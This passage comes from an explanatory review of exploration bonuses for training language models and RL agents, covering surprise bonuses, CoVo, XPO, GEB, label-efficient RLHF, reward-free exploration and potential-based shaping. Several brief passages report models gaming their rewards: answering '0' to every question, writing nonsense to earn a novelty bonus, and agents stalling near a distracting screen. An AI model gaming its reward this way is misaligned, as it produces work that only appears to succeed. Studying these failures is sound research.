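Their simpler bonus measures surprise, the average of minus the logarithm of each token's probability:

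surprise = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token)

with T for the number of tokens. (Perplexity, the more familiar measure, is the exponential of this number.) A surprise of 0.1 means that the model gave its tokens a probability of about 90% on average, and 0.5 means about 61%. The reward becomes

r + β_t · min(|r|/κ, α · surprise)

where r is the checker's verdict, α is a scaling factor set to 1, and κ is 3. The bonus can therefore never exceed a third of the reward's absolute value, apart from the weight β_t.

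When β_t is 1, a correct solution earns 1.10 if its surprise is 0.1 and 1.33 if its surprise is 0.5. Wrong solutions with the same surprise values earn −0.90 and −0.67. Unusual correct solutions therefore earn the most and confident mistakes the least, and a wrong solution can never earn more than a correct one.

The other bonus is for algorithms with a value network, or critic. Dai and colleagues give the critic up to 16 outputs, train them on different samples of the solutions, and use the standard deviation of the outputs as the bonus. They prove that, for a simplified class of problems, this bonus approaches a count-based one as data accumulates. In their experiments, the bonus fell steadily during training.

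Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on AIME, a hard American school math competition. The surprise bonus raised accuracy from 20.8% to 23.3% on the 2024 problems and from 21.0% to 23.5% on the 2025 problems. Using critics with four outputs raised accuracy by about four percentage points over the ordinary version of their algorithm, and using critics with 16 outputs raised it by about two and a half. Dai and colleagues summarize the overall gain as roughly three points, which is about one more problem solved per year, since each year has only 30 problems.

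The gain from the surprise bonus depended on how its weight changed during training. With a constant weight, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Two schedules that lowered the weight gradually gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and one that kept it high and then dropped it abruptly gave 50.6%. The headline result uses this last schedule, which scored highest on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain, so some of its lead could be luck.

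The bonus also affected how well the model's confidence tracked its accuracy. Early in ordinary training, correct solutions had lower perplexity than wrong ones. This gap disappeared as training went on, a change that Dai and colleagues call calibration collapse. With the surprise bonus, the gap persisted.

### The cap depends on where zero lies

When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, zero separates the two. A reward learned from preference labels has an arbitrary offset, so its zero doesn't mark that boundary and the cap has a different effect.

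With κ still 3 and β_t still 1, suppose summary A has a learned reward of 0.6 and a surprise of 0.1, while summary B has a learned reward of 0.3 and a surprise of 0.8. The cap limits B's bonus to 0.1, so A scores higher, 0.7 to 0.4. Adding 3 to every learned reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, but it raises B's cap to 1.1. B then gets its full bonus of 0.8 and scores higher, 4.1 to 3.7.

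The cap would also change during training. On TL;DR, Gemma-2B's average reward score was −0.52 before RLHF and 0.90 after it. For an answer with the average score, the cap would start at 0.17, fall to zero when the score reached zero, and then rise to 0.30. Exploration would therefore be weakest partway through training, for a reason unrelated to the task.

This problem arises even when the rewards come from a checker. If the checker returned 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, wrong solutions would get no bonus. The training algorithm here, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts their average reward, so adding the same constant to every reward affects training only because the bonus is capped.

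One remedy would be to cap the bonus at a fraction of the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, since a constant shift in the rewards doesn't change that spread. The version with several critic outputs already comes close to this. It caps the bonus using the advantage, which is how much better an answer turns out than the critic predicted, and most of a constant shift cancels out of the advantage once the critic has learned it.

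### Training without labels or a checker

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses no external signal. Its method, CoVo, samples several solutions to a question and collects the different final answers. After each step of a solution, it computes the probability the model assigns to each of these answers. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer was more probable, as a fraction of the solution's length.

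If the steps of a five-step solution are numbered from 0 to 4 and another answer leads at steps 0 and 2, consistency is 3/5, or 0.6, and volatility is 2/5, or 0.4. CoVo rewards high consistency and low volatility. It averages over all solutions with the same final answer, in a way that limits the effect of outliers. It also adds a curiosity bonus for improbable steps, with a penalty to keep a few very unlikely tokens from dominating. CoVo includes the bonus because its comparison needs different answers, and training tends to make them all alike.

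On a standard set of 500 maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CoVo scored 68.2%, compared with 67.6% for the best method that trained on correct answers. On a Llama model of similar size, CoVo reached 51.2%, compared with 51.8%. Each difference amounts to three problems. Both kinds of training scored only a few points higher than giving the original models worked examples in the prompt.

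Zhang and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for giving the majority answer can reply "0" to every question and always agree with itself. Steps that all point firmly to "0" would also be perfectly consistent. CoVo focuses on questions where the samples disagree, and its bonus helps maintain that disagreement. But neither part of its reward contains outside information about whether an answer is right, so the method works only to the extent that the model's consistent answers are correct.

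### Failures and repairs in 2026

In October 2026, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) tested the simple sum directly by adding a random network distillation bonus to DAPO, a common algorithm for training with a checker. The answers became more diverse, but maths accuracy fell slightly and the model scored lower on general knowledge tests than it had before training. Punjwani and Goldblum attribute this to the maths reward covering only a narrow part of what a language model knows. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn the full reward, so training has no signal to correct the loss.

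This bonus applied only to correct solutions. When Punjwani and Goldblum applied it to all solutions, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by writing new kinds of nonsense. However, they tested the simple sum with the bonus weight that suited the alternative they were promoting, so a smaller weight might have done less harm.

The alternative is to train an "explorer" model with the bonus. A filter removes its solutions that are wrong, unfinished or stuck in repetition loops, then keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem. A separate student model learns to imitate at most 500 of these per round and then trains with a reward for correctness alone. For the same amount of training, the student beat ordinary DAPO on maths and avoided the loss of general knowledge. One round also beat a DAPO run four times as long. The filter is harder to build for summaries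 or advice, because a reward model would have to replace the correctness checker, and answers it overrated would pass the filter.

*ExTra* (2026) also limits novelty rewards to correct answers and adds them after GRPO has normalised the task reward. Adding them earlier can reduce the reward for other correct answers. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one correct answer receives an extra 0.8 for novelty before normalisation, the values become about 1.46, 0.40, −0.93 and −0.93. The other correct answer loses more than half of its reward, whereas adding the novelty reward after normalisation leaves it at 1.

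For learned rewards, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) replaces the correctness test with a prompt-dependent threshold on the reward model's score. An answer above the threshold earns a bonus based on how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar of five alternatives. The method subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting, all of which can make an answer look different without making it better.

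Two other tests found no clear benefit from a bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by looking up documents. One version added a bonus of 0.1 when an attempt retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent without this bonus extended its abilities further, but the comparison is uneven because a memory fault stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed research ideas and was rewarded for how well they worked when carried out. A penalty for resembling earlier ideas kept the proposals varied but did not markedly improve the results.

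Most research on exploration for language models uses rewards from automatic checkers rather than human feedback. A survey passage in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen exploration methods for language models and presents them as additions to training with verifiable rewards. CD-RLHF is one of the few direct tests of a curiosity bonus with a reward model trained on human preferences.

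Variety can also come from changing the task reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. They added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight. With a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the training reward kept rising after the stories stopped improving. Changing the criteria preserved more of the model's variety. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the model trained this way beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for the model trained on the fixed list. Human readers preferred the stories from the changing criteria to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

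*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uncertainty about what people want to produce varied answers. Its objective uses a distribution over possible rewards and scores a set of answers together. Suppose half of all readers want a short reply and half want a detailed one, and a set of two replies succeeds if either suits the reader. Two short replies succeed half the time, while a short reply and a detailed one always succeed. If the reader's preference were known, offering both kinds would have no advantage.

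## Does optimism about uncertain rewards save human labels?

Exploration has saved many labels in simulation, but the largest reported saving also depended on other changes to the training method. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Their method also updated the model continuously as labels came in, and a reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Optimism in the strict sense means acting as if uncertain answers were as good as the evidence allows. Support for it consists mostly of theorems and gains of a few percentage points.

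Developers can add exploration to RLHF in three places. They can add a bonus to the reward that the policy trains on, as CD-RLHF does for text and RUNE does for robot arms. They can change how they fit the reward model to the labels, so that untested answers get higher rewards than the labels alone would justify. Or they can change only which answers they show to the labellers.

### Optimism with two options

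Suppose a language model can write summaries in a plain style or as a list. People have compared hundreds of plain summaries, so their reward is known to be between 0.55 and 0.65. People have seen only a few lists, so the reward for those could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A model trained on the best guesses, which are the midpoints 0.6 and 0.5, writes plain summaries. Nobody then labels any more lists, so the guess of 0.5 for lists never improves.

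An optimistic method compares the tops of the ranges, 0.65 and 0.8, and writes lists. If lists really are worth 0.8, the model has found something better. If they are worth 0.3, new labels soon pull the top of their range below 0.65 and the model goes back to plain summaries, having wasted a few labels. (All this assumes that people are still labelling.)

An optimistic method also ignores uncertainty about options that can't be the best. If summaries in verse are worth between 0.1 and 0.5, their range is four times as wide as that of plain summaries, but verse still can't be the best option. An optimistic method uses no labels on verse, whereas a method that only looks for uncertainty might.

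### XPO adds one term to preference training

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, apply optimism to language models with a method called XPO. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO takes the rule that the best policy under the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref · exp(R/c), and turns it around:

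R = c · log(p / p_ref) + a constant for the prompt

where p is the answer's probability under the trained model and c is again the constant in the penalty. The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can put the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model until the labels become probable.

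In the online version of DPO, the model writes two answers, a labeller picks one, the model trains on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats. The only exploration comes from the randomness with which the model writes. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail badly. They construct a problem with two possible answers in which online DPO has a fair chance of staying well short of the best policy for

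½ · exp(1 / (8c))

rounds. With c = 0.02, this is about 260 rounds, and with c = 0.01 it is about 134,000. The reference model in this example almost never writes the better answer, so the labeller doesn't get to see it. A small c is also what developers need if they want the model to move far from the reference model.

XPO changes two things. One answer in each pair now comes from the reference model, and training minimises the DPO loss plus

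α · Σ log p(reference answer)

where the sum runs over all the reference model's answers so far and α sets the strength of the term. Suppose the reference model writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and there are no labels yet. If the trained model copies these probabilities, the average of log p over reference answers is −0.33. If it writes each answer half the time, the average is −0.69, and if it writes B 90% of the time, −2.08. Minimising the term therefore moves the model towards B, until labels show that B is worse.

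The link to optimism comes from the constant in the formula for R. For the best policy, this constant equals the highest value any policy can reach on that prompt after the KL penalty. If A's reward is known and the model lowers A's probability, the constant must rise to keep the equation balanced. The model then behaves as if something better than A were available.

### What the XPO theorem assumes

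Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall from the best policy, after T labelled pairs, is at most about

(V + R_max) · exp(2 · R_max) · √(C · log N / T)

leaving out constants and smaller logarithms. R_max is the range of possible rewards, V limits how far the implied rewards can go, and N is the number of policies under consideration. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. The bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/c), which is the improvement over online DPO.

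The coverability coefficient, C, measures how much the policies overlap. It is the smallest number for which some single mixture of answers exists such that no policy produces any answer more than C times as often as the mixture does. When C is small, labels collected for one policy are informative about the others. In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible answers, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

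The proof also assumes that the best policy is among those under consideration, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that each action has one certain result. The last assumption holds for text but not for a robot arm that sometimes slips. The number of labels the guarantee requires grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because labels about a large difference nearly always come out the same way and it is hard to learn its size from them. Going from a range of 1 to a range of 2 multiplies the number by at least 55. Xie and colleagues point out that every earlier guarantee for Bradley-Terry labels has the same problem.

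The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that training finds the true minimum of the XPO loss. The added term makes the loss non-convex, so training can settle somewhere else. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to be harder to find as c shrinks, but XPO has its advantage over online DPO when c is small.

Their experiment trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters over three rounds, with a preference model as the labeller. After the last round, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks, while DPO without the added term scored 27.3 and 24.9. After the first round, XPO was slightly behind on both. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs, so these leads of about 2 points could be due to chance.

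They also compare XPO with a published model that generated four times as many answers in training and scored 31.7 and 23.1. XPO and plain DPO, trained on the same small amount of data, both beat that model on Arena-Hard, so the saving there can't be credited to the exploration term.

### When an optimistic bonus cancels out

Two other methods from 2024, SELM and VPO, derive their bonuses more directly. While fitting the reward model, they also push up the highest value that any policy could reach under it. This is meant to make the reward model assign high rewards to answers that no label has ruled out. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows that bonuses derived this way don't produce optimism.

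With the KL penalty, the highest value for a prompt is

c · log(average of exp(R / c) over the reference model's answers)

Raising this value in small steps lifts each answer's reward in proportion to its probability under the policy that is currently best. If A and B have equal rewards, that policy is the reference model itself, so A, with a probability of 0.9, gets nine times the lift of B, which has a probability of 0.1 and is the answer that needs exploring. Li and colleagues give a similar informal explanation, in which the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model and the reward model then raises rewards for answers the policy already favors.

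For the ordinary KL penalty, however, the paper's proof shows that the bonus has no effect on the final policy. The reward model can raise the value by adding the same constant to every answer, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy. In DPO the bonus is always zero. There exp(R/c) equals p/p_ref, so its average under p_ref is the sum of the model's own probabilities, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. For a model that writes A and B equally often, the average is 0.9 · (0.5/0.9) + 0.1 · (0.5/0.1) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The paper's summary describes a pull towards likely answers under the KL penalty too, but the proofs show it only for other penalties. A separate reward model might still develop this pull during training, because each small step favours A.

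The bonus does harm with other penalties. One is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. The bonus then becomes the average of log(p/p_ref) over reference answers. It is 0 for a model that copies the reference model and −0.37 for one that writes A and B equally often, so it discourages the model from trying B. Li and colleagues tested the uncorrected bonus on two language models with two alternative penalties, and it lowered the win rate in three of the four cases.

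This objection applies more to the mathematics behind the bonuses than to the programs people run. In practice, SELM and VPO both depart from their derivations in ways that happen to restore some optimism. SELM ends up with the same kind of term as XPO, one that lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. XPO's own derivation is different, and Li and colleagues object that it works only for the KL penalty.

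### The repair and its results

Li and colleagues' General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model's probabilities, to cancel the pull towards them. In its simplest version, with the KL penalty, the bonus is

−(average of p over the reference model's answers)

In the example, it is −0.82 for a model that copies the reference model and −0.50 for one that writes A and B equally often, so moving towards B now increases it. Two other versions replace p with different functions. XPO's term belongs to the same family.

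Li and colleagues define optimism narrowly, requiring the bonus to most strongly favor answers that training has rarely sampled. They use the reference model's probabilities as a substitute for that sampling history. An answer can be rare because nobody has tried it or because it is nonsense, and the bonus doesn't distinguish between the two. GPT-4 rated GEB's answers about as coherent as DPO's, so the nonsense stayed limited in practice.

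Li and colleagues also apply the bonus only to answers that the labeller rejected, to avoid making the preferred answers less likely. They argue that this keeps the optimism because rejected answers tend to be rare. Their argument is hard to follow because the bonus lowers the probability of the answers it applies to. Some of GEB's gain may come from penalising rejected answers more heavily than DPO does.

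The GEB experiments used two models, one from the Mistral family and one from the Llama family, with a reward model as the labeller and five runs per method. Under the KL penalty, Mistral's win rate against its starting point was 77.5% without a bonus and between 79.6% and 80.6% with the three versions of GEB. Llama's win rate was 72.9% without a bonus and between 73.9% and 74.6% with GEB. Over both models and three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. A single run of XPO matched the weakest version of GEB on Mistral but fell slightly below plain DPO on Llama.

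The gains were larger where correct answers were rare. Li and colleagues took a set of maths problems and removed those that the reference model could solve within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000 and counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The share solved rose from 23% to between 28% and 29% on AIME 2025, and from 58% to between 65% and 66% on a set of olympiad problems. The contrast was clearest in an artificial test with 1,000 options, where the reference model almost never picked the best one. DPO settled on a worse option, while all three versions of GEB found the best.

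These results fit the theory well, because a bonus should matter most when ordinary sampling misses the good answers. But they compare scores after the same number of labels, so they don't measure how many labels the bonus saves.

### Choosing which answers to label

Asghari and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measured this directly. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt, and plotted its performance against the number of labels. They compared four methods:

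| Method | Which model writes the answers | Which pair the labeller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the initial model | a random pair |
| Periodic | a model retrained every 25,600 labels | a random pair |
| Online | a model updated after every 64 labels | a random pair out of 16 answers |
| Online with exploration | a model updated after every 64 labels | the most informative pair out of 16 answers |

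To find the most informative pair, the exploring method adds 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model. Each head combines a fixed random network with one trained on the labels, so the heads' predictions differ where labels are scarce. For each of the 120 possible pairs, every head predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer one answer to the other. The method then picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

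The variance of the heads' predictions is a better guide to which pairs to label than how close their average is to 0.5. Suppose three heads give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one pair, and 0.5 each for another. Both averages are 0.5, but the variance is 0.06 for the first pair and 0 for the second. All three heads predict that the second pair's answers are equally good, and a label would add no information. For one of the paper's prompts, which asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

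This method selects answers for labeling by uncertainty and is not optimistic in the sense of the summary example. It can use a label on two poor answers if the heads disagree about which is worse, although all 16 answers come from the current model and so tend to improve as it trains. The disagreement also never enters the reward. The language model trains on a separate head that gives a single best estimate, whereas in RUNE the agent earns a bonus for the disagreement.

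### How much of the tenfold saving comes from exploration?

Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work on language models reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor of two to five, while their exploring method reduced it tenfold compared with their offline method.

The tenfold figure combines several changes. The online method already does much better than the offline one, because its labels are for answers that the current model writes as it improves. It also needs what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to the training signal for each answer. That signal is the predicted probability that the answer beats the other one in its pair, minus one half. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed unless the researchers slowed training or went back to an earlier version of the model, and both of those reduced performance.

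The two online methods differ mainly in how they pick the pair to label, so the gap between them shows the effect of exploration alone. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves, and the exploring method does better. They conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains. But they state the saving in labels only for the exploring method against the offline one, so the tenfold saving is the effect of the whole system. They give no figure for how much of it would remain if the labeller saw random pairs.

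The labels in this experiment came from a simulator instead of people. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both answers, then picked one at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This is more realistic than the scripted teachers in the robot experiments, because the labels sometimes contradict each other. Asghari and colleagues also chose a labeller much larger than Gemma, so that its preferences would be too complex for the trained model to capture fully. But the same simulator was also used to compute the final win rates, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn the simulator's preferences. With real labellers, as with RUNE, part of the disagreement might reflect inconsistent labels instead of missing data.

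Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of 1,000 times, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each method. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the offline method ever received. The projection is also very sensitive to b. Going from 20,000 labels to a million is a factor of 50, and for the offline method to keep up it would have to go from 200,000 to a billion, a factor of 5,000. This implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230 times instead of 1,000.

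### Exploring before anyone labels

The online method needs labellers throughout training. Collecting even 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and the model has to wait for answers in each one. Theorists have studied the opposite arrangement, in which the agent does all its exploring before it receives any information about the reward.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) describes two versions of this problem. In reward-free exploration, the agent has to be ready for any reward. In reward-agnostic exploration, the reward will come from a fairly small set that the agent knows in advance. In both, the agent explores, then learns the reward, and then has to produce a nearly optimal policy without exploring further.

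For reward-free exploration, the number of practice episodes grows with the number of actions, the square of the number of states, the cube of the episode length, and the inverse square of the permitted error. Halving the permitted error or doubling the number of states therefore quadruples the number of episodes. Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can improve on this, apart from constants and logarithms, when the environment's rules may differ from step to step. In the reward-agnostic version, the number of episodes grows only in proportion to the number of states, so with 100 states, knowing the set of possible rewards reduces the number of episodes by a factor of about 100.

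An earlier algorithm, from *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), already achieved this rate, but only when the permitted error was extremely small. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, and ignoring constants, the error had to be below about 0.00000000002. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises this limit to about 0.001.

Their agent explores using rewards that the algorithm constructs to make it cover every reachable state and action as evenly as possible. This resembles PEBBLE's first phase, in which the robot arm receives only a novelty bonus. Once the algorithm receives the real reward, it switches to pessimism and subtracts a penalty wherever it has little data. Optimism would make no sense then, because the agent can't go back and check.

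These theorems assume that the exact reward eventually becomes known. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exact reward with preference labels. Its algorithm, REGIME, first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then picks pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that earlier pairs did not cover, and records one attempt by each policy. People label all the recordings in a single batch, a reward model trains on the labels, and the algorithm computes the best policy for the learned reward.

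Zhan and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the robot arm, these might be how close the hand is to the handle and how far the drawer is open. If all the pairs so far differ in the position of the hand, the next pair should differ in the position of the drawer. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the number of features and the inverse square of the permitted error. It doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is, because the agent handles that complexity during its own practice, without labels. As with XPO, the number of labels grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

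Labellers can then work in parallel, and the same recordings can be used for other tasks whose rewards use the same features. However, the labels can't steer exploration towards what people turn out to like. Asghari and colleagues' offline method has the same disadvantage, and it was the weakest of their four. But it used random pairs from the initial model without trying to vary them, so its poor result is not evidence against choosing the recordings carefully in advance.

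## Can the bonus change what the trained agent ends up doing?

The bonus can change what the trained agent does, even if the learned reward is exactly right. Training favors the policy with the highest combined reward, and that policy may earn less task reward than another one. Researchers have devised bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged, but some agents trained with them never reached that policy. The task reward in these experiments was a game score or a fixed goal, so errors in a learned reward can't explain the results.

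### A distant goal and a flickering screen

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which takes 20 steps and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and the way to the goal offers no bonus. Going straight there has a return of 0.99¹⁹, or 0.826. Next to the agent is a screen that shows random images, and watching it earns a bonus b at every step. Watching forever has a return of

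b / (1 − 0.99) = 100b

so watching wins once b exceeds about 0.008. With a bonus weight of 0.05, a raw bonus of 0.17 is enough.

The agent does best either to leave at once or to keep watching indefinitely. Each step of delay loses it 1% of 0.826, again about 0.008, so if one step of watching is worthwhile, the next one is too. If the episode had a time limit, the agent would instead watch until it had just enough time left to reach the goal, unless the bonus was several times larger.

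### Noise and danger

Burda, Edwards and colleagues built a real version of this example for their large-scale study of curiosity by putting a television in a simulated maze. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent rewarded for failed predictions can become "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. The problem can also arise by accident. In 2023, a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon with an exploration bonus, and the game's flickering bushes had the same effect.

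Random network distillation is less affected by noise, because its predictor has to match the output of a fixed network instead of predicting what happens next. But on *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with this bonus started to seek out danger once they had run out of easy novelty, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls". This is probably because dangerous situations often kill the agent, so it sees few of them and they stay unfamiliar.

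Random events can also keep this bonus from fading. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small world with a goal at the top that gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there. At the start of each episode, the program scattered red dots at random along a corridor at the bottom. The agent saw only a five-by-five patch around itself, and the changing arrangements of dots kept looking new. Over five runs, agents with the bonus did worse than agents without it, because the corridor distracted them from the goal.

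### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that noise keeps alive

A count bonus fades whatever the screen shows, as long as it counts visits to the agent's position and not images. With a weight of 0.05, the nth step of watching adds 0.05/√n to the reward. After 36 steps, this is less than what the agent loses by waiting, so it leaves for the goal. The disagreement between forward models fades too, but the prediction error of a single forward model stays high because the images are random.

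If the bonus fades to zero, the combined reward becomes equal to the task reward, so both have the same best policy. In practice, the bonus can fail to fade even without noise. Normalisation may scale the shrinking bonus back up, and GIRIL's model is frozen, so its bonus can't shrink through learning.

A fading bonus can also do lasting damage before it disappears. At the start of training every place is new, so bonuses are spread evenly, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with a map. An agent may then spend its early training in the corridor and settle into that behavior. The corridor stops earning a bonus once it is familiar, but if the agent has never seen the goal, it has no incentive to go there either.

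### Why potential-based shaping cancels out

Other added rewards can also distract an agent from its task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. It learned to ride in small circles, because it was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this with potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The score Φ could be closeness to the goal, for example. This is the same term that EPIC ignores when it compares rewards.

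The reason it works becomes clear when the additions are written out with their discounts:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After N steps, the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. From any later state s, the shaping likewise changes the value of every action by −Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

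Suppose Φ is 0.2 at one point and 0.6 at a point nearer the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, riding to the nearer point earns 0.394, and riding back loses 0.398 after discounting, so the full circle loses about 0.004.

Episodes that end need extra care, as Grześ showed in 2017. If two policies both end their episodes after 20 steps, one in a state where Φ is 0.6 and the other where Φ is 0.2, the leftover term adds 0.33 more to the first policy's return, regardless of the task reward. Setting Φ to zero at the end of every episode removes this difference.

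The potential can change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the potential used on arriving in a state is also used on leaving it. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the cancellation fails if a program updates the arrival term of a stored step but keeps the old departure term. Updating both terms to the current potential preserves the cancellation for that potential, but the agent then trains on a slightly different problem after each update.

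Ordinary exploration bonuses don't have this form. They pay the agent for reaching a new place and never take the payment back.

### PBIM and GRM take the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert almost any bonus. Their method, PBIM (Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation), pays the bonus normally until the last step of the episode. At that step the agent receives

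−(b₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + b₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + b_{N−2}/γ)

where b₀, b₁ and so on are the earlier bonuses and N is the number of steps. Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the discounting of the last step. If an agent earns bonuses of 0.5 and 0.3 in a three-step episode with γ at 0.99, the correction is −0.81. After discounting, the bonuses are worth 0.797 and the correction −0.797.

At any point in the episode, the correction will therefore subtract the bonuses the agent has already earned, whatever it does next, and cancel any it earns later. The agent's remaining actions can't change the total from bonuses and corrections, so only the task reward separates good actions from bad ones. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions. Curiosity and random network distillation meet this condition, but some other intrinsic rewards don't, such as empowerment, which rewards an agent for reaching states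 from which its future actions have a large effect.

A bonus that always adds up to zero can still help because the agent has to learn from experience about the distant penalty that cancels it. Until its value estimates include that penalty, the agent goes after the bonus and may come across the task reward on the way.

Delaying the correction can teach the agent that late parts of an episode are bad, because a bonus that is nearly always positive is followed by one large penalty. Those late parts are often the ones the agent needs to explore. The normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected correction is zero.

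Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in the follow-up paper, allows the correction to come earlier. Its two rules are that each bonus must be taken back exactly once in total, and never before the agent has received it. In the version they tested, the correction comes after a delay of D steps:

bₜ − bₜ₋_D / γᴰ

At the end of the episode, GRM cancels any bonuses it has not already cancelled. A delay of 0 removes the bonus, and a delay as long as the episode makes GRM equivalent to PBIM. Forbes and colleagues also prove that GRM can express every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

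### Results on two small grids

The first test was MiniGrid DoorKey, a puzzle in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The bonus for the nth visit to a square in an episode was the bonus weight divided by n, with visits counted separately when the agent was carrying the key.

Forbes and colleagues worked out when an agent gets more total reward by stalling. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the goal within reach, waiting one step reduces the discounted goal reward by 0.01. If the bonus weight is 0.005, a second step on a new square adds a bonus of 0.0025, so waiting lowers the total. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a weight of 0.02, waiting one step reduces the goal reward by 0.005, but the second and third steps on the square add bonuses of 0.01 and 0.0067. Under the best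 policy for the combined reward, the agent therefore waits before going to the goal.

The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Values near 635 mean the agent hardly ever reached the goal.

| Method | Weight 0.005, discount 0.99 | Weight 0.02, discount 0.995 | Weight 0.025, discount 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
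| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| GRM with D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM with D = 10, not normalised | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM with D = 1, not normalised | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |

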